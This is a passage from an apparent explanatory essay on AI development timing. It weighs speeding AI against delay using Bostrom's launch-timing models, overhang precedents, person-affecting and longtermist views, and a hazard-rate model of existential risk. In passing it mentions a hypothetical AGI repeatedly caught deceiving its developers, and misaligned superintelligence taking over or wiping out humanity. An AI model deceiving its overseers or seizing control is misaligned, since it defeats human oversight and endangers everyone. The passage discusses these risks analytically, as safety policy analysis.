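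Conjecture made a different objection, arguing that GPT-2 and GPT-3 turned the whole field toward ever larger general-purpose language models, that this was not inevitable, and that most other directions would have been safer. If so, a speed-up can change what people build as well as when they build it, and no exchange rate between time now and time later can capture that.

### Spending and computing power since 2023

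If speeding up AI borrows time from later, progress should slow down at some point before AGI, but it has not slowed yet. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of general capability rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). That is a 77% increase, though not all of the money is for AI. The largest AI data center in operation uses about 946 megawatts (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

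The reader who thought companies had plenty of room to spend more in 2023 was therefore right. The burst of progress around ChatGPT did not use up that room, and it may have helped bring in far more money than before. This doesn't prove that the speed-up was permanent, because nobody knows how much companies would have spent without it. Spending also can't keep growing by 77% a year, since after four more years at that rate the four companies would be spending about $7 trillion a year.

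A slowdown will probably come, but it helps alignment researchers only if it comes before AGI does. If developers reach AGI while spending is still rising fast, researchers will have lost the early time without gaining any extra time later. Computing power also keeps growing after spending levels off, because a company that buys the same number of chips every year has more of them each year until the old ones wear out.

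A commenter from AI Impacts said the group had looked at data on AI and other technologies and found no sign that a fast advance slows later progress. The commenter called this work very preliminary and not at all rigorous, and said that a technology near its limits might behave differently. The finding still counts a little against Christiano's figure of half a year.

### Overhangs in other technologies

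The other half of the argument is that a halt would lead to a sudden jump. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress. A precedent needs a steady trend, a pause caused by an outside event such as a war or a ban, and then a rapid return to the old trend because some important input kept improving during the pause.

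The closest match is the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't seriously resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once someone put one in a car, the record rose extremely fast for two years, though not quite to the old trend, and then stalled again. But few people were trying to break the record, and they had little money. AI Impacts suggests that someone would have built a jet car earlier if the technology had mattered more.

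Two other cases look similar on a graph, but nobody had imposed a pause in either. Optical cables stalled and then caught up because the next design needed three changes at once, and particle accelerators improved in bursts as new designs replaced old ones. When the United States ended its ban on alcohol in 1933, people were drinking less than before the ban, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. People who want to relax the rules on nuclear power hope that reactors will become about ten times cheaper. If the price could jump to where the trend of the 1960s would have taken it, they would expect reactors to become a million times cheaper.

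AI Impacts offers three explanations. Governments rarely lift a temporary ban completely. Investors and talented people leave a field when a ban makes its future doubtful, and the talent is slow to return. The input may also stop improving if most of the demand for it came from the banned technology. This last explanation has become more persuasive for AI. According to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026), $89 billion of the chip maker's $96 billion in revenue came from data centers. A long halt to AI development would remove much of the money that pays for better chips, so the overhang would grow more slowly than in the five-year example.

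These cases don't rule out an overhang in AI. A developer can use any good chip for a larger training run as soon as a ban ends, whereas a racing team has to design a new car around a new engine. AI Impacts still considers an overhang plausible and dangerous, but not the most likely result of a pause. The size of the overhang also depends on the length of the pause. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows by only 19% during a six-month pause.

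### Reaching AGI early and then waiting

In the arguments so far, speed helps if it makes the last stage before AGI longer. Another proposal is to hurry toward AGI and then wait before launching it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models this by dividing the time until launch into Phase 1, which lasts until AGI is ready to launch, and Phase 2, which is any pause after that. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can then test the real system, raise its capabilities gradually and have it help with their work. After that, he expects the easy gains to run out.

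In one of his eight scenarios, AGI is five years away, and the remaining risk falls by 5% in each of those years. Once AGI exists, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, then 25% for one year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year from then on.

The five early years cut the original risk by 23%, leaving 0.95^5, or about 77%, of it. The first 1.3 years after AGI cut the risk by 48%, leaving 0.3^0.3 × 0.75, or about 52%. At the early rate, a 48% cut would take nearly 13 years.

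*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best choices for this scenario in two cases. In the first, AGI arrives after five years regardless, and people choose only how long to pause. In the second, they can also shorten Phase 1, even to zero. The starting risk is the chance of catastrophe if someone launched AGI today.

| Starting risk | Best pause if AGI takes five years | Best time from now until launch if AGI can come sooner |
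|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 9.4 months | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 7.2 years |
| 95% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 99% | 5.7 years | 10.7 years |

At starting risks of 20% and 50%, the best plan is to skip the five early years and then pause for 1.3 years. At 80% and above, people should launch later than they would have without any pause. This sudden change comes partly from the rates of safety progress Bostrom chose. After the windfall, safety work continues at the early rate for five more years, so anyone who plans to launch within 6.3 years loses nothing by having AGI to study from the start. People who want to wait longer would reach the period of 2% progress, so they do better to use some of the early years as well.

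Hurrying does not make AGI safer in this model. With a starting risk of 50%, skipping the early years and then pausing for 1.3 years leaves a 26% risk at launch, while keeping the early years and taking the same pause leaves 20%. Bostrom prefers the first plan partly because he counts the interests of people alive today. On his assumptions, about 12% of them would die during the extra five years. He also gives less weight to benefits that come later. Someone who wants only to avoid a catastrophe should take both the early years and the pause.

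The model supports hurrying as a safety measure only if the total wait is limited. If people will tolerate a wait of at most 1.3 years, they should wait after AGI exists, which cuts the risk by 48%, rather than before, which cuts it by about 6%. Grace's argument for saving a limited amount of delay until the end uses the same reasoning.

These rates are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. If safety work in the first 1.3 years after AGI went half as fast, at 35% and then 12.5% a year, it would cut the risk by 23%, the same as the five early years. The rates would be lower still if, as Byrnes imagines, a team kept catching its AGI in deception but had no idea how to stop it. Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A, a proposal for countries to pause AI in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts. In their account, alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months, so Plan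 A allows the pause to continue until alignment is solved.

Bostrom also assumes that all the risk of an AI catastrophe comes at launch, so an AGI can do no harm while researchers study it. He does consider that this period may be dangerous in other ways, for instance because systems close to AGI help people make biological weapons. If the death rate doubled once AGI existed, the best pause at a starting risk of 95% would fall from five years to 1.3, assuming AGI still took five years to arrive. If medicine instead cut the death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause at a starting risk of 50% would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3.

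### Whether the pause would happen

If the starting risk is 50% and people hurry for the sake of a pause that never happens, they launch with that 50% risk, whereas five early years would have reduced it to 39% even without a pause. Suppose that going slowly rules out any pause, and hurrying gives some chance of the full 1.3-year pause. By Bostrom's rates, hurrying is then safer only if that chance is above 47%. If the slow path still has a 20% chance of a pause, the hurried path needs a 63% chance. If both paths have the same chance, the slow one is always safer.

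The question is therefore whether hurrying makes a pause more likely. There are two reasons to think so: Altman claims that coordination is easier on short timelines, and, as noted earlier, more companies catch up during a delay. But Bostrom notes that nobody can currently tell which company is ahead, and that the leader is ahead by only a few months. At his rates, a company that paused for the whole of a three-month lead would cut the risk by about 26%. This is slightly more than five early years achieve, but much less than the full pause. If Rodriguez and Cox are right about how long alignment takes, three months would reduce the risk far less. Companies do sometimes stop work for safety reasons, but the pause OpenAI announced in August 2026 covered only some of its training and lasted two weeks, Axios reported.

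A safety-minded company may want to speed up so that it has enough of a lead to pause later. Grace tested this kind of reasoning with a simple model of two competitors, one of which puts everything into speed. In her example, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the other company is somewhat more likely to misuse AGI even if it is aligned. Switching entirely to safety reduces the careful company's chance of winning from 50% to zero, but it is still the company's best choice because half of its safety work also benefits the winner. The numbers are invented and Grace says the model is flawed, but it shows that a company can't assume that being first is worth giving up safety work.

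Governments could make a pause last longer than one company's lead would allow. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centers are idle. He finds a pause by the leading company more attractive in some ways, because it ends when a competitor catches up. A government ban could push work into the military or to less careful countries. It could also become permanent, since governments have tended to extend temporary bans, though the same tendency makes a sudden jump afterwards less likely. An overhang could also build up during a late pause, since chips and methods would keep improving while the AGI was held back.

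People who give up time now by speeding up AGI usually don't decide whether to pause later. A researcher who publishes a training technique brings AGI closer, but company leaders or politicians will decide, perhaps years later, whether to wait before launching it. Bostrom thinks the date of AGI is harder to change than the length of the pause, and that a small change in the pause probably matters more than a small change in the date. Someone who accepts his model can therefore work on making a late pause possible without bringing AGI closer, for example by developing ways for countries to check each other's data centers.

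## What delay costs people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse aging, many of those who die during a delay would otherwise have lived for centuries. People who want more research time have to weigh those deaths against the benefits of delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom's working paper proposing to hurry to AGI and then pause, makes the fullest case that waiting does harm.

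Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, and building superintelligence to surgery. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, and her small daily risk of a fatal heart attack adds up. Surgery might kill her immediately, but if it succeeds, she gains many years in better health. Bostrom rejects other writers' comparison to Russian roulette because most people who refuse to build superintelligence will die within a few decades anyway.

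In this paper, Bostrom takes the *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, a catastrophe that kills everyone is bad because people alive today would lose years of life, and the absence of later generations does not make it worse. He sets aside the impersonal view, which also counts people who may exist later.

### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom estimates that the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's chance of dying at about 0.07% a year, the rate for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another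 1,400 years on average.

If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, life expectancy after it is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At 97%, people would have a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, which gives an average of 42 years.

The threshold is much lower if superintelligence does less for health. If it adds only 20 years, perhaps because nobody can stop aging, people can expect 60 years instead of 40, and the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years are also twice as good as life today, the threshold rises to 67%.

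Bostrom considers 1,400 years a cautious figure, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But the calculation assumes everyone gets the treatment, and a commenter objected that wealthy people or leading countries might keep it for themselves. If only one person in ten gets it, average life expectancy after a successful launch is 176 years and the threshold is 77%. If only one in a hundred gets it, those figures fall to about 54 years and 25%.

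Another commenter pointed out that the model leaves out a third outcome, in which a few people use an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else, an outcome that very long lives would make worse.

### Choosing when to launch

Even if launching now is better than never launching, it may be worse than launching in ten years, so Bostrom adds time to the model. He assumes that each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in each year before launch, which implies a remaining life expectancy of 40 years without a launch. He also assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining catastrophe risk each year.

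Suppose the risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk to 18%, so everyone who survives the year has a chance of living 1,400 years that is two percentage points higher. That is worth 28 years on average. But about 2.5% of people die during the year, and each of them loses an 82% chance of living 1,400 years. Averaged over everyone, that loss is also about 28 years, so it hardly matters whether people wait.

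If the risk starts at 50%, waiting a year lowers it by five percentage points, which adds 70 years to life expectancy. Deaths during that year subtract about 19 years, so people should wait. If the risk starts at 5%, the same wait lowers it by half a point and adds seven years, while the deaths subtract about 33, so people should launch at once.

More generally, let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* the rate of safety progress. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*). Bostrom's equations imply that people should wait until the risk is no higher than (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), then launch. The table gives this threshold for different rates of progress, along with the paper's waiting times for four starting risks.

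| Share of risk that safety work removes each year | Launch when risk falls to | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

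(The paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A commenter found the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Both very slow and very fast progress can shorten the wait. If safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year, waiting achieves so little that people should accept a risk of up to 69%. If it removes 90% each year, they should wait until the risk is about 1%, which takes under two years even from a starting risk of 50%. The long waits come at rates in between, when each year helps enough to justify another but the risk takes many years to fall.

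The 8-month wait in the table raises life expectancy by less than one year out of about 1,120, so launching at once would be almost as good by this measure. The longer waits matter more, because launching at once would be considerably worse than waiting if the risk starts at 50%.

### Does it have to be 1,400 years?

One commenter thought Bostrom had picked 1,400 years so that the tables would contain some variety. The commenter argued that with a million or a billion years, people should launch immediately in all but extreme cases. Bostrom replied that he had chosen the number "somewhat arbitrarily" to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is quite high, because he had seen opponents of AI claim the opposite. He added that in his fuller models, an immediate launch isn't best in every ordinary case, even if people would live for a billion years.

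The simple timing model doesn't either. In the next table, safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, and the waits come from the same formula.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest risk at which now beats never | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
| 100 years | 60% | 5.2 years | 13.9 years |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
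| 1 billion years | Nearly 100% | 5 months | 9.1 years |

If the starting risk is 50%, raising the expected lifespan with superintelligence from 1,400 years to a billion shortens the best wait by only about three months. When the possible gain is already so large, increasing it changes little, because people mainly need to maximize their chance of living to receive it. Expecting a much smaller gain matters far more. Someone who expects superintelligence to add 20 years of life should wait about ten years longer than Bostrom's figures suggest.

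### Discounting, better lives and dislike of risk

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* next considers people who care less about a year of life the further away it is. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, the 1,400 years with superintelligence are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years without it are worth about 18. If safety work makes no progress, this discounting lowers the highest risk worth taking from 97% to 44%.

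Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. If it is twice as good, people have more reason to hurry. But this effect has a limit. Even a life 10,000 times better wouldn't justify launching at once in every case, because people would need to survive the launch to enjoy it.

A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the best wait before launch. When lives become longer but no better, it favors waiting longer. With 10% safety progress and a starting risk of 50%, raising the rate from 1.5% to 3% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 11.3. If life after launch is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 6.7, because impatient people want the better life to start sooner.

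Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom accounts for this risk aversion by valuing each extra year of life slightly less than the one before, and he bases the size of the reduction on health economics research. With his medium setting, a person would refuse the coin toss, and 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years instead of 35 times.

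The paper adds these changes one after another, so each row below includes the ones above it.

| What people value | 20% starting risk, 10% progress | 50% starting risk, 10% progress | 80% starting risk, no progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life equally | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Launch at once |
| Later years less, by 3% a year | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years | Never launch |
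| Life after launch twice as much | Launch at once | Wait 6.7 years | Never launch |
| Extra years less as they add up | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 8.4 years | Never launch |

With steady safety progress, the changes partly cancel out. With no progress, a single change reverses the decision. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom criticizes the paper for sometimes recommending an immediate launch at a risk of 95%. It does so only if safety work achieves nothing and people value every year equally. If they instead discount future years at 3%, the answer is never to launch.

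### How many people die during a delay

The assumption that 2.5% of people die each year makes short delays look more harmful than they are. With about 8.3 billion people alive, that would be over 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the population. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most people die near the end of their expected years, while the model spreads their deaths evenly.

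This makes a large difference. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year and 0.75% of people die each year, the launch should wait until the risk falls to about 6%, not 19%. From a starting risk of 20%, the wait grows from eight months to about ten years, even allowing for a higher death rate as today's population ages. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his exact numbers, but this simplification consistently favors launching sooner.

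The choice of death rate can also change the answer in the three-case model of the worried researcher and the optimist. Suppose an action brings AGI two years closer and does nothing for safety. The researcher thinks the lost time would add 2.6 percentage points to a 35% risk. At Bostrom's death rate, nearly 5% of people would die in those two years, and 65% of them would have lived very long lives if AGI had arrived earlier. Arriving early is worth about as much as lowering the risk by three points, so she should take the action. At the real death rate it is worth less than one point, so she should refuse. The optimist thinks the lost time would add 1.04 points to a 15.2% risk. Arriving early is worth about four points at Bostrom's rate but only 1.1 at the real one, so the optimist should still take the action, but only barely.

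A delay also affects people very differently depending on their age. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to give everyone. A ten-year delay would add roughly one percentage point to that person's chance of dying, while safety progress of 10% a year would cut a 20% catastrophe risk to 7%. By the formula, someone with about eight years left to live should want to launch as soon as the risk falls to 54%.

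Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to want AI to be launched sooner than people with comfortable lives do. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories do, would therefore favor going faster. Poor countries have younger populations, but he thinks people there still have fewer years left on average because they die younger.

Someone might object that a person who reaches 70 has had a full life, so AI should not endanger the young for the sake of the old. Bostrom accepts that this view would favor a considerably longer wait, but he thinks people hold it mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

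Medical progress without superintelligence would reduce the harm of waiting. If people became confident that aging would slow by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to put off launching superintelligence for 50 years. A commenter complained that he gives no probability for such a breakthrough, although it would change his results so much. Others suggested cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify waiting longer. But he said research on aging had been slow and few people choose cryonics, even though he sees a decent chance that current methods already preserve enough of the brain for revival.

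### What people want besides more years

Jan Kulveit objected that a count of healthy years leaves out other things people value, including happy lives for their children, the survival of the world, and living in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that caring about children favors waiting, but caring about elderly parents favors hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel. He thought AI might help people understand the world by explaining it better. He said the desire for the world to survive belonged in a separate analysis.

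That last preference need not be strong to change the answer. A commenter recoded Bostrom's model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of the eight months in Bostrom's table. The risk at launch would be about 6%, and they could still expect about 1,000 years of life. Every wait in the table grew by at least four years. So even people who care mostly about themselves have a reason to wait much longer, because the extra years reduce what they hope to gain by so little.

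The same reader based a harsher objection on one of the paper's footnotes, which lets the probability of catastrophe be read as the share of humanity that dies. The simple model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. The reader expected nearly everyone to find the second option horrifying, but argued that anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have children. People who reject the second option should therefore reject the first too.

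Bostrom answered that he intended the simple model to show only that life expectancy would rise under its assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model ignores how the benefits are distributed. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance isn't, even if the results are the same. When some people are certain to die so that others can live for centuries, the outcome is also extremely unequal, which many people think is bad in itself.

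These replies explain why someone might find the second choice worse, but they don't make the first attractive. They also limit what the 97% figure can show, because if people reject an exchange that raises average life expectancy, raising it isn't enough to justify a launch. The objection also applies to the fuller models, as the reader noted. With a starting risk of 50% and 5% safety progress, people maximize their life expectancy by launching when the risk is still 32%.

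Another commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out. Bostrom replied that governments already come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. But as the commenter answered, a government can care less about future people without being indifferent to human extinction.

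Haggstrom adds that people have never agreed to the gamble. He expects that most ordinary people would be baffled if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and that few would accept even a 1% risk. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence, and he faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

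Kulveit had similarly complained that the surgery comparison let a social planner take the decision away from the patient. Bostrom replied that patients still make the final choice, and that someone can analyze an operation's consequences without deciding who should have the right to approve it. That is a fair defense of doing the calculation. But unlike a heart patient, who risks only her own life, a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's, including those of young and healthy people who would lose little by waiting.

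### Why the calculation is not a policy

Bostrom himself says that his results don't support any particular policy. Nobody can simply choose the date of superintelligence, and anything people do to change it will have other effects. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he lists 14 ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits:

- A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. If nobody heeds the calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave the warning lose credibility. Campaigns can also radicalize some supporters, polarize the debate, and lead AI companies and officials to shut out safety researchers.
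- Development may continue in secret or in less careful countries. An exemption for national security could move it into the military. Countries may cheat on an agreement or accuse each other of cheating, and all the attention could convince governments that AI is too important to let a rival lead.
- Badly designed rules could create paperwork and slow down useful products without making anything safer. A pause could cause a recession, and people who expect less from the future may fight harder over what there is. It would also leave them exposed for longer to dangers that better AI could reduce, and enforcing it could move the world toward totalitarian rule.
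- When the pause ends, developers may have an overhang of computing power and methods to use all at once. Or it may never end.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these, and some are unlikely to happen together. For example, a pause too weak to stop development in other countries is unlikely to be strong enough to last forever. A commenter argued that many of the items describe a pause that failed, which is no reason to speed up. That is true of a call for a pause that nobody heeds, but an attempted pause that pushes the work into military projects could leave people worse off than if nobody had tried. Bostrom also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research from governments that would rather pay for it than accept a pause.

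He pays particular attention to pauses that never end. Leaders might postpone a launch every time the date arrived, much as people who have resolved to swim often hesitate at the edge of cold water. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may also have its own reasons to wait. The model does not lead to endless delay, because the risk keeps falling during the wait, and someone who repeats the calculation a year later finds that the remaining wait is a year shorter. One commenter thought it did, on the grounds that the average person would always have 40 years left and so would always want to wait another three.

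Kulveit and Haggstrom both doubt that the disclaimer about policy will have much effect. They expect people to treat the paper as support for speeding up AI, while Bostrom can say he was only exploring one view. Haggstrom worries especially that it will encourage Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Bostrom conceded to Kulveit that people may well misuse the paper in this way. He said he doesn't necessarily hold the person-affecting view himself, but that it could be part of a more complicated ethical position.

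Most of the harms on Bostrom's list come from governments enforcing a pause or from people campaigning for one. A researcher who keeps a training technique to herself doesn't create an enforcement agency or give one country a reason to accuse another of cheating. If she accepts the person-affecting view, the main harm she has to weigh is the number of people who would die during the delay. At the real death rate, that number is about a third of what Bostrom's model assumes.

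## How future generations change the calculation

On the impersonal view, the deaths during a delay matter much less, because far more lives depend on whether humanity survives. Bostrom made this argument 23 years before his paper on when to launch superintelligence. It is the strongest argument for accepting delay, although its starting point seems to favor hurrying.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, a vast group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars. If each star could support ten billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once. A century has about three billion seconds, so if people live for a century, each second's delay in settling the region prevents over ten trillion lives. He puts the loss at about 10^29 lives a second if minds could run on computers powered by the stars. Speeding up technology even slightly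 therefore seems to do more good than almost anything else.

But a delay loses only a small part of this future, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom therefore gives priority to reducing *existential risk*, the chance that a disaster wipes out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limits what it can become. If the future lasts a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of it. Adding one percentage point of existential risk loses 1% of it on average, as much as a delay of ten million years. The number of stars and people doesn't affect this comparison, since it multiplies both losses equally.

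On this view, a two-year delay is worth accepting if it cuts the risk by more than two in a billion. The optimist in the three-case model would give up two years of research so that fewer people die waiting for AGI. Once future generations count, the optimist should refuse, because losing that time adds about one percentage point of risk. But delay isn't always better, and the worried researcher should still publish the technique that lowers her overall risk by 0.4 percentage points.

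### How long the future has to be

Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living and that a person's happiness counts the same however many others are happy and whenever it occurs. He says some discounting of the future wouldn't change his conclusion, but the discount would have to be small. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 1% of the future's effective length. That length shrinks quickly if later years count for less or if humanity is likely to die out anyway.

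| What limits the future | Effective length | Delay worth accepting to cut risk by one point |
|---|---|---|
| It ends after a billion years | 1 billion years | 10 million years |
| Each year counts 0.1% less than the one before | 1,000 years | 10 years |
| Humanity has a 20% chance of extinction every century | 500 years | 5 years |
| Each year counts 1% less | 100 years | 1 year |
| Each year counts 3% less | 33 years | 4 months |

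The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged conclusions like Bostrom's on the grounds that the risk may continue, in a paper that Riley Harris summarized in 2023. If every century is dangerous, surviving this one gains humanity only a few more. Someone who wants to delay AI for the sake of the far future therefore has to believe that the danger will eventually pass. An aligned superintelligence might help to end the danger by preventing later disasters, but nobody knows whether it would.

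### Barnett's case against the argument

Matthew Barnett, who favors faster AI development, doubts that Bostrom's argument applies to AI (*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, 2026). He contrasts AI with a giant asteroid, which might leave nobody to settle the galaxies. An AI that killed everyone would presumably still exist, and might build a civilization and settle them itself. Barnett calls the death of eight billion people an absolute disaster, but thinks it should be weighed against the lives that AI could save, not against 10^23 future ones.

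Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one, because he thinks nearly a billion people would die in the meantime whom AI might have saved. (At today's death rate, the total is about 620 million.)

Barnett had argued earlier that the usual case for delay favors the human species without justifying that preference. A utilitarian who counts everyone's happiness equally should count AI minds too. These minds might not be conscious or might have worse values, but Barnett said people who want a delay rarely argue for either claim. He thought an AI civilization might turn out better or worse than a human one, and that nobody had enough evidence to say which. Bostrom's larger estimate also counts minds that run on computers, so his argument doesn't depend on future people being biological.

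A commenter, Denkenberger, replied that Barnett's argument works only if the human and AI futures are equal in value to within one part in a billion. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now may only postpone it, so that people keep control for a short time by astronomical standards. Denkenberger also thought people would probably lose control eventually, but pointed out that the stakes remain enormous unless this is certain. If preventing a takeover has only a 1% chance of keeping people in control for a billion years, and the human future would be only 10% better than the AI one, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point is still worth a delay of 10,000 years.

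This reply works only if the human future would be better on average than the AI one. If Barnett is right that nobody can tell which is better, the large possible gains and losses cancel. Other commenters offered reasons to expect the AI future to be worse. Charlie Guthmann suspected that a single AI that wiped everyone out would be worse than him at turning resources into anything he valued. Dylan Richardson thought AI minds might be too strange to build a civilization, and made a "random guess" of 50% that they would have only brief mental states tied to particular tasks. These reasons don't depend on loyalty to the human species, though they are guesses.

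Toby Tremlett noted that some AI disasters would leave no AI behind. If someone used AI to make a pathogen that killed everyone before machines could maintain themselves, the power plants would fail and the computers would stop, an outcome as final as Barnett's asteroid. Even someone who gives AI minds full moral weight might also want more time to learn how to make those minds happy and cooperative. Barnett answers that people might instead spend the time entrenching their own biases.

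Barnett also says nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, since experts can't agree on what housing rules will do over 20 or 30 years. This is a good objection to most claims about the far future, but extinction is unusual because people can't recover from it. Guthmann objects that Barnett can't claim ignorance about AI's harms while taking its benefits for granted.

But Barnett also doubts that delay reduces the risk of extinction. He thinks the risk is very low, and that AI will become safer as people use it and fix what goes wrong, as happened with planes and anesthesia. If he is right, waiting would gain very little, no matter how many future people we count. Another commenter, titotal, agreed that people learn by using technology, but thought this was a reason not to speed up, because sudden changes are harder to adapt to.

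### Getting through a dangerous period faster

Someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival might still want technology to advance faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a model in which danger depends on what technology exists. They call the chance of catastrophe per unit of time the *hazard rate*. If *A* is the level of technology and δ(*A*) the hazard rate at that level, the total risk over time is

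*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) d*t* = ∫ δ(*A*) / (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*

and the chance of surviving is e^−*X*. The expression on the right adds up the risk by level of technology instead of by date. Since the speed of progress, d*A*/d*t*, is in the denominator, humanity faces less risk at each level if it passes through more quickly.

Suppose an early stage lasts 20 years with a hazard rate of 0.5% a year, and a late stage lasts 10 years with a rate of 2% a year. After that, technology is safe. The total risk *X* is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so humanity has a 74% chance of surviving. If progress is twice as fast, the late stage begins 10 years sooner, but both stages are over in 15 years. *X* falls to 0.15 and the chance of survival rises to 86%. If humanity instead stops all progress in the early stage, it has a 61% chance of surviving a century and less than a 1% chance of surviving a thousand years.

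Danger may instead come from the transition to a new technology. The first launch of a superintelligence, for example, might be dangerous however long people waited before it. To include such risks, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard rate by the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Faster progress shortens the dangerous period but makes each moment of it riskier. If society's safety measures stay the same, total risk is therefore proportional to the speed raised to the power ζ − 1. The table shows what doubling the speed does to the 74% chance of survival.

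| ζ | Total risk *X* at double speed | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (danger depends only on the level) | 0.15 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 74% |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 65% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 55% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty. In their model, the hazard rate first rises as technology advances and then falls, so faster growth brings the safer period closer. In one simulation, humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival, and a sudden ten-year jump in all technology raises this by about 0.7 percentage points. That gain is much smaller than the 2.6 points the worried researcher expects to lose if AGI comes two years sooner.

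The benefit of greater wealth also depends on how well governments use it. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, argued that fear of being conquered can lead countries to develop dangerous technology no matter how rich they are.

### Which kind of danger AI poses

AI can pose both ongoing risks and transition risks. If people can use widely available models to create pandemics, the danger continues until someone develops good defenses. The risk that a misaligned superintelligence takes over is more like a transition risk, as in Bostrom's launch models, because much of it comes when people first launch a system whose behavior they can't predict.

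People disagree about which description fits AI better partly because they disagree about what makes AI safer. Barnett argues that people make technology safer by using it, in which case faster progress also brings safety sooner. But safety work won't keep up if Soares is right that the most important alignment research needs calendar time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example that fits Soares's view. In it, protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while the danger rises with technology, so speeding up technology enough can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero.

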